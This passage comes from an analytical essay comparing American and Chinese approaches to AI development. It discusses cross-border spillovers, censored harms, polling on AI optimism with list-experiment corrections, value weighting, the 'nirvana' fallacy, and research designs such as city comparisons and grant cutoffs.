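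People and chips also move between the two countries. Wang points out that many researchers from China work in American laboratories, drawn by higher salaries, more computing power and talented colleagues. DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, and made by a Taiwanese one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had also trained on the output of its models. If so, American investors paid for part of what people now cite as a Chinese success.

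Americans benefit from Chinese AI work in turn. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, which Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap". A growing number of Silicon Valley startups also prefer to build on Chinese models. Customers of these companies get cheaper products, and anyone who simply compared the two countries would credit the savings to the American model of development.

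Rivalry between the United States and China changes what both governments do. American defence circles noticed China's 2017 AI plan at once, and Transformer describes a sponsored article of the time that likened the contest to the space race. The Trump administration called its 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*. Beijing pushes data centres towards Chinese chips largely because Washington restricts China's access to American ones. This rivalry accounts for some of what looks like state direction in China and some of the American hurry to release models.

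The two systems are hard to compare because each benefits from the other. Research that American companies publish makes Chinese planning look more productive than it would be alone, and free Chinese AI models make the American market look cheaper. Vaccine trials have a similar problem, because unvaccinated people may stay healthy when their vaccinated neighbours can't infect them, and the vaccine then looks less useful than it is. Today's record would therefore be a poor guide to the results if every country adopted the same system.

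### Harms that nobody records

American courts and reporters expose many of the harms described in earlier sections, while China has fewer ways to expose them. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports that crashes involving self-driving technology have drawn wide attention online in China, but censors have removed the posts. It adds that officials may be silencing pessimists because the government is promoting AI as a source of growth.

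Suppose an American companion app and a Chinese one each seriously harm 100 teenagers. If lawyers, doctors and journalists uncover 40 of the American cases and 5 of the Chinese ones, the American app will look eight times as dangerous in a count of known cases. Correcting the count would require knowing what share of cases comes to light in each country, and nobody knows how many stay hidden.

Chinese court records have become harder to use as well. Courts uploaded about 19 million judgments to a public database in 2020 and only about 10 million in 2022. A researcher who finds few Chinese lawsuits over AI can't tell whether people rarely sue or whether the courts left most of the judgments unpublished.

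Chinese censorship is selective. In March 2025, three students died when a Xiaomi car crashed shortly after its driver-assistance system handed control back to the driver. Chinese media covered the accident widely, and within weeks regulators restricted how carmakers could advertise such systems. Information is also hard to get in the United States, where companies settle lawsuits on confidential terms and outsiders learn about unreleased models mainly from leaks and from what the laboratories choose to publish.

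The bias can also run against China. Foreign journalists and American government agencies look hard for Chinese failures, and a clinic in Gansu that uses AI well is unlikely to make international news. The best protection is to rely on evidence that neither government controls. For example, outsiders can test open-weight models, so safety tests of DeepSeek's models are less prone to bias than counts of injured users.

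Even the number of people who use AI is uncertain. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* collects several estimates. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found almost equal use, at 56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States. In a University of Melbourne survey that Stanford HAI cites, over 80 percent of Chinese employees said they regularly used AI at work, far more than in most Western countries.

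China is therefore behind, level or ahead, depending on the source. The Melbourne figure covers only employees, and the survey recruited people online. In poorer countries, online samples tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population. The survey's designers say that differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education, but the adjustment can't add people who weren't online to answer.

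### Chinese optimism about AI

Defenders of state direction can point to a very large gap in opinion polls. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 30 countries in spring 2025, and Stanford HAI published the results along with figures for China.

| Share who agree, 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI products make me excited | 84% | 38% |
| AI products make me nervous | 40% | 64% |
| I trust companies that use AI to protect my data | 72% | 33% |
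| AI has profoundly changed my daily life in the past 3–5 years | 85% | 39% |

Another poll, by the public relations firm Edelman, had a similar result. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports that 54 percent of Chinese respondents embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17 percent of Americans.

The wording of the questions affects these numbers. Ipsos respondents judged each statement separately, so they could agree that AI made them both excited and nervous. The two Chinese figures, 84 and 40 percent, add up to 124, so at least 24 percent of the Chinese respondents must have agreed with both. Pew made people choose between being mainly excited, mainly concerned or equally both, and no more than three in ten chose "mainly excited" in any of its 25 countries. Pew did not poll China that year, but Chinese enthusiasm would probably look weaker with its question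 too.

The polls also do not show that state direction produced China's optimism about AI. Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia are among the most enthusiastic countries too, and none of them directs AI development the way China does. Like China, they have had decades of economic growth, which may be a simpler explanation.

The Star's *The East-West AI divide* (2026) quotes the writer Wang on a Chinese woman who now has a Xiaomi phone and delivery drones outside her apartment. To someone with her experience, AI looks like "the next turn of a wheel that has only ever spun forward". Many Chinese people are also proud that their country can compete with the United States. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, attributes the gap between the two groups to different economic outlooks and job prospects. If economic growth explains the gap, the polls measure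 people's experience of the past 40 years more than their experience of AI policy.

Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* offers a darker explanation. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million Chinese workers had lost jobs in state enterprises, and many who found no new work were told it was their own fault. The anthropologist Xiang Biao says people came away from this period with a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will be left behind for good. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. Someone who signs up out of fear of losing their job may still tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. In one survey the essay cites, 95 percent were willing to accept AI, while 49 percent thought it would replace jobs.

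Control of the media could have a similar effect. The New York Times reports that Chinese state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines. A person who reads mostly good news about AI may be sincerely optimistic and still change their mind on learning about the crashes. Better information would correct this optimism, but the people Asterisk describes, who adopt AI out of fear, already know their jobs are in danger.

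Polls about trust in governments are hard to use for other reasons. Only 31 percent of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the chart. The chart has no figure for China, the most important comparison here. Pew asked Americans a similar question, about regulating AI effectively, and 44 percent expressed trust.

Measures of foreign opinion of China depend on which countries are polled. In Pew's 2025 poll of 25 countries, a median of 27 percent trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 53 percent for the European Union. Pew polled 37 countries in 2026, and The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that people in many of them, including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, trusted China more than the United States. None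 of those four was in the earlier poll, so their answers don't show that opinion had shifted.

### Whether people answer frankly

Some Chinese respondents may also give pollsters the answers that seem safe. Researchers can estimate how many by using a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing their own view.

Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", "I have been abroad" and "I enjoy cooking". The second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, "I support the government". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true for them. If the first group averages 1.4 and the second 2.0, the sensitive statement must be true for about 60 percent of the second group. Nobody can tell which individuals those are unless someone in that group answers zero or four. Researchers choose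 the harmless statements to make such answers rare.

Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90 percent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50 and 70 percent in the list experiments. In an earlier online survey by Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019), people overstated their support for the political system by about 25 percentage points on each of four questions.

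List experiments have weaknesses too. Carter and colleagues think true support may be lower still, because some people won't trust even this method. But Timothy Frye and colleagues, who used list experiments to study Vladimir Putin's popularity in Russia, warned that people may undercount the items on a longer list even when none are sensitive, which would make support look too low. The estimates are also imprecise, with a margin of error of around 8 points for 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers.

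No one seems to have published a list experiment on Chinese attitudes to AI, but the political results help to estimate how much people might overstate their excitement. If they overstated it by 25 points, the true figure would be 59 percent, still well above the American 38. Even an exaggeration of 40 points, about the largest that Carter and colleagues found for the Party, would leave 44 percent. AI is also a safer subject than the Party, so fear of answering frankly probably explains only a small part of the gap in excitement. It could explain much more of how people answer when asked whether the government regulates AI well.

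### How much weight each goal deserves

Even if researchers overcame all these problems and scored each model accurately, they might still disagree about which one serves the public better. In an invented example, model A scores 8 out of 10 on access to AI and 3 on liberty, while model B scores 5 on access and 7 on liberty. Let *w* be the share of the total weight that someone gives to access, so that liberty gets 1 − *w*.

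- Model A's total is 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 5*w*.
- Model B's total is 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − 2*w*.

A scores higher than B only if 3 + 5*w* is greater than 7 − 2*w*, which means that *w*, the weight given to access, must be more than 4/7, or about 57 percent. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore prefer different models. Someone who cares equally about the two goals prefers B, by 6 to 5.5, while someone who gives access 60 percent of the weight prefers A, by 6 to 5.8.

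The result also depends on how the scores are made. If a new study raised A's score for liberty from 3 to 4, the dividing line would fall from 57 to 50 percent. There is also no natural basis for treating one point of liberty as equal to one point of access. A researcher who split liberty into separate scores for privacy, speech and fair trials, and weighted each the same as access, would give liberty three-quarters of the total weight, perhaps without noticing.

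An average also doesn't show who bears the loss. A score of 3 for liberty might mean that everyone lives with moderate restrictions, or that most people live much as they would elsewhere while the police detain members of one minority for praying. Many people would accept the first situation in return for cheap AI but reject the second.

Some philosophers reject this kind of arithmetic. John Rawls argued that a reasonably well-off society may not trade basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, for economic gains. Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, however good the purpose. In the example, someone with this view might require a score of at least 4 for liberty. Model A would then fail even if its access score rose to 10.

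The Chinese government has instead put the right to subsistence first since 1991, arguing that other rights mean little to people who are starving. Rawls partly agreed, since he limited his rule to societies with the means to follow it. But a country that builds some of the world's best AI models is well past subsistence, and its people can have AI without giving up the right to a fair trial.

Absolute limits have problems too. Taken literally, a rule that liberty always comes first would forbid a very small loss of privacy that saved thousands of lives. Most people who believe in such limits therefore apply them only to a short list of serious wrongs, such as detention without trial, and accept trade-offs elsewhere. The United States could also fail such a test, for example if immigration officers detained a citizen because a face-scanning app was wrong.

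### Comparing one side's ideals with the other's practice

Many arguments about the two models go wrong because they compare what one side hopes for with what the other has done. The economist Harold Demsetz described this mistake in *Information and Efficiency* (1969) and called it the "nirvana" approach. He was criticising Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private companies invest too little in invention. Demsetz replied that a market can fall short of an ideal and still do better than any government that might actually replace it.

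The same reasoning applies to criticism of governments. Idle data centres, for example, are evidence against Chinese planning only if private investors in the same position would have wasted less.

In *Pure socialism is pure idealism*, Carlos Martinez, an editor of the website Friends of Socialist China, makes a similar complaint on China's behalf. He was answering a *Jacobin* review of a Chinese migrant worker's memoir. The review attributed China's economic rise to the brutal exploitation of millions of workers. Martinez accepts that conditions were harsh but objects that the reviewer measured China against an imagined utopia. He would compare it with other countries that make goods for foreign companies, such as Bangladesh, where wages are lower and living standards have risen less.

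China has to be compared with a real alternative, but there is more than one. South Korea and Taiwan were also poor in the 1950s, and both are now much richer per person than China and hold free elections. But they were dictatorships for much of their fastest growth, so they don't settle the argument either. A critic who compares China with Bangladesh and one who compares it with South Korea can both claim to be realistic and reach opposite conclusions.

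Martinez also makes the mistake he criticises. He praises China's 2026 guidelines on pay, hours and insurance for platform workers, and contrasts them with the large sums Uber and Deliveroo have spent in court to avoid treating their workers as employees. This compares what China has promised with what the companies have done. A fair comparison would compare the guidelines with New York City's minimum wage for delivery workers, or Uber's conduct with Meituan's.

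Americans who compare the competition described in economics textbooks with Chinese censorship as it exists are judging their own system by its ideals and China's by its practice. A company's stated public purpose is no better as evidence than a ministry's five-year plan, because both describe aims and the results still have to be measured.

### Studies that could do better

Researchers can compare cities within China instead of whole countries. These cities run different policies under the same national government, so comparing them removes differences in political system, language and chip controls. *AI-tocracy*, the study of police purchases and protests, used this kind of variation.

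Suppose ten Chinese cities start subsidising computing power for AI startups and ten similar cities don't. Over two years, startups' sales rise from 100 to 160 in the first group and from 100 to 130 in the second. The subsidy seems to have added 30, provided that sales in both groups would otherwise have grown equally. Researchers can check whether sales grew equally before the subsidy. They also have to check whether startups moved to get the money. If companies with sales of 10 moved from the second group to the first, the totals without those moves would have been 150 and 140, and the subsidy added only 10.

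Researchers can also learn from policy changes, particularly when a new rule covers some people and not others. Since July 2026, China has barred 17-year-olds, but not 18-year-olds, from having virtual partners. Researchers could compare the sleep, friendships and mental health of the two age groups before and after that date. Many Chinese students leave home for university at 18, which could also affect these outcomes, but they did so before the rule too, so comparing the change in each group largely deals with that problem.

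Companies sometimes sell nearly the same product under two sets of rules. MiniMax offers a companion app called Xingye in China and a similar one called Talkie abroad. Researchers who tested how Talkie's characters respond when a user says goodbye could run the same test on Xingye. MiniMax runs both apps for profit, so a large difference in the responses would suggest that Chinese regulation was the cause, although it could also reflect what users in each country like.

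Researchers can test whether state money helps companies by comparing firms that received it with firms that were similar beforehand but did not. A stricter version uses grant competitions. If a programme funds applicants who score at least 70, companies that score 71 and 69 are probably almost equally good, so any large difference between them later is likely to come from the grant.

Economists have studied government grants to small companies in both the United States and China, though not for AI. Sabrina Howell (2017) found that a small, early research grant from the US Department of Energy roughly doubled a company's chance of attracting venture capital. Yanbo Wang, Jizhen Li and Jeffrey Furman (2017) found no sign that grants from China's Innofund, a programme for small technology companies, improved the companies' survival, patenting or chance of attracting venture capital. They also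 found that some companies received grants despite scoring too low to qualify.

The two programmes supported different industries at different stages, so the contrast doesn't prove that American officials choose better. But the comparison shows that researchers can measure what public money achieves if a government keeps its scores for applicants and lets outsiders see them. Researchers could run the same test on the AI grants Chinese cities now hand out, but only if the cities record which companies they turned down.
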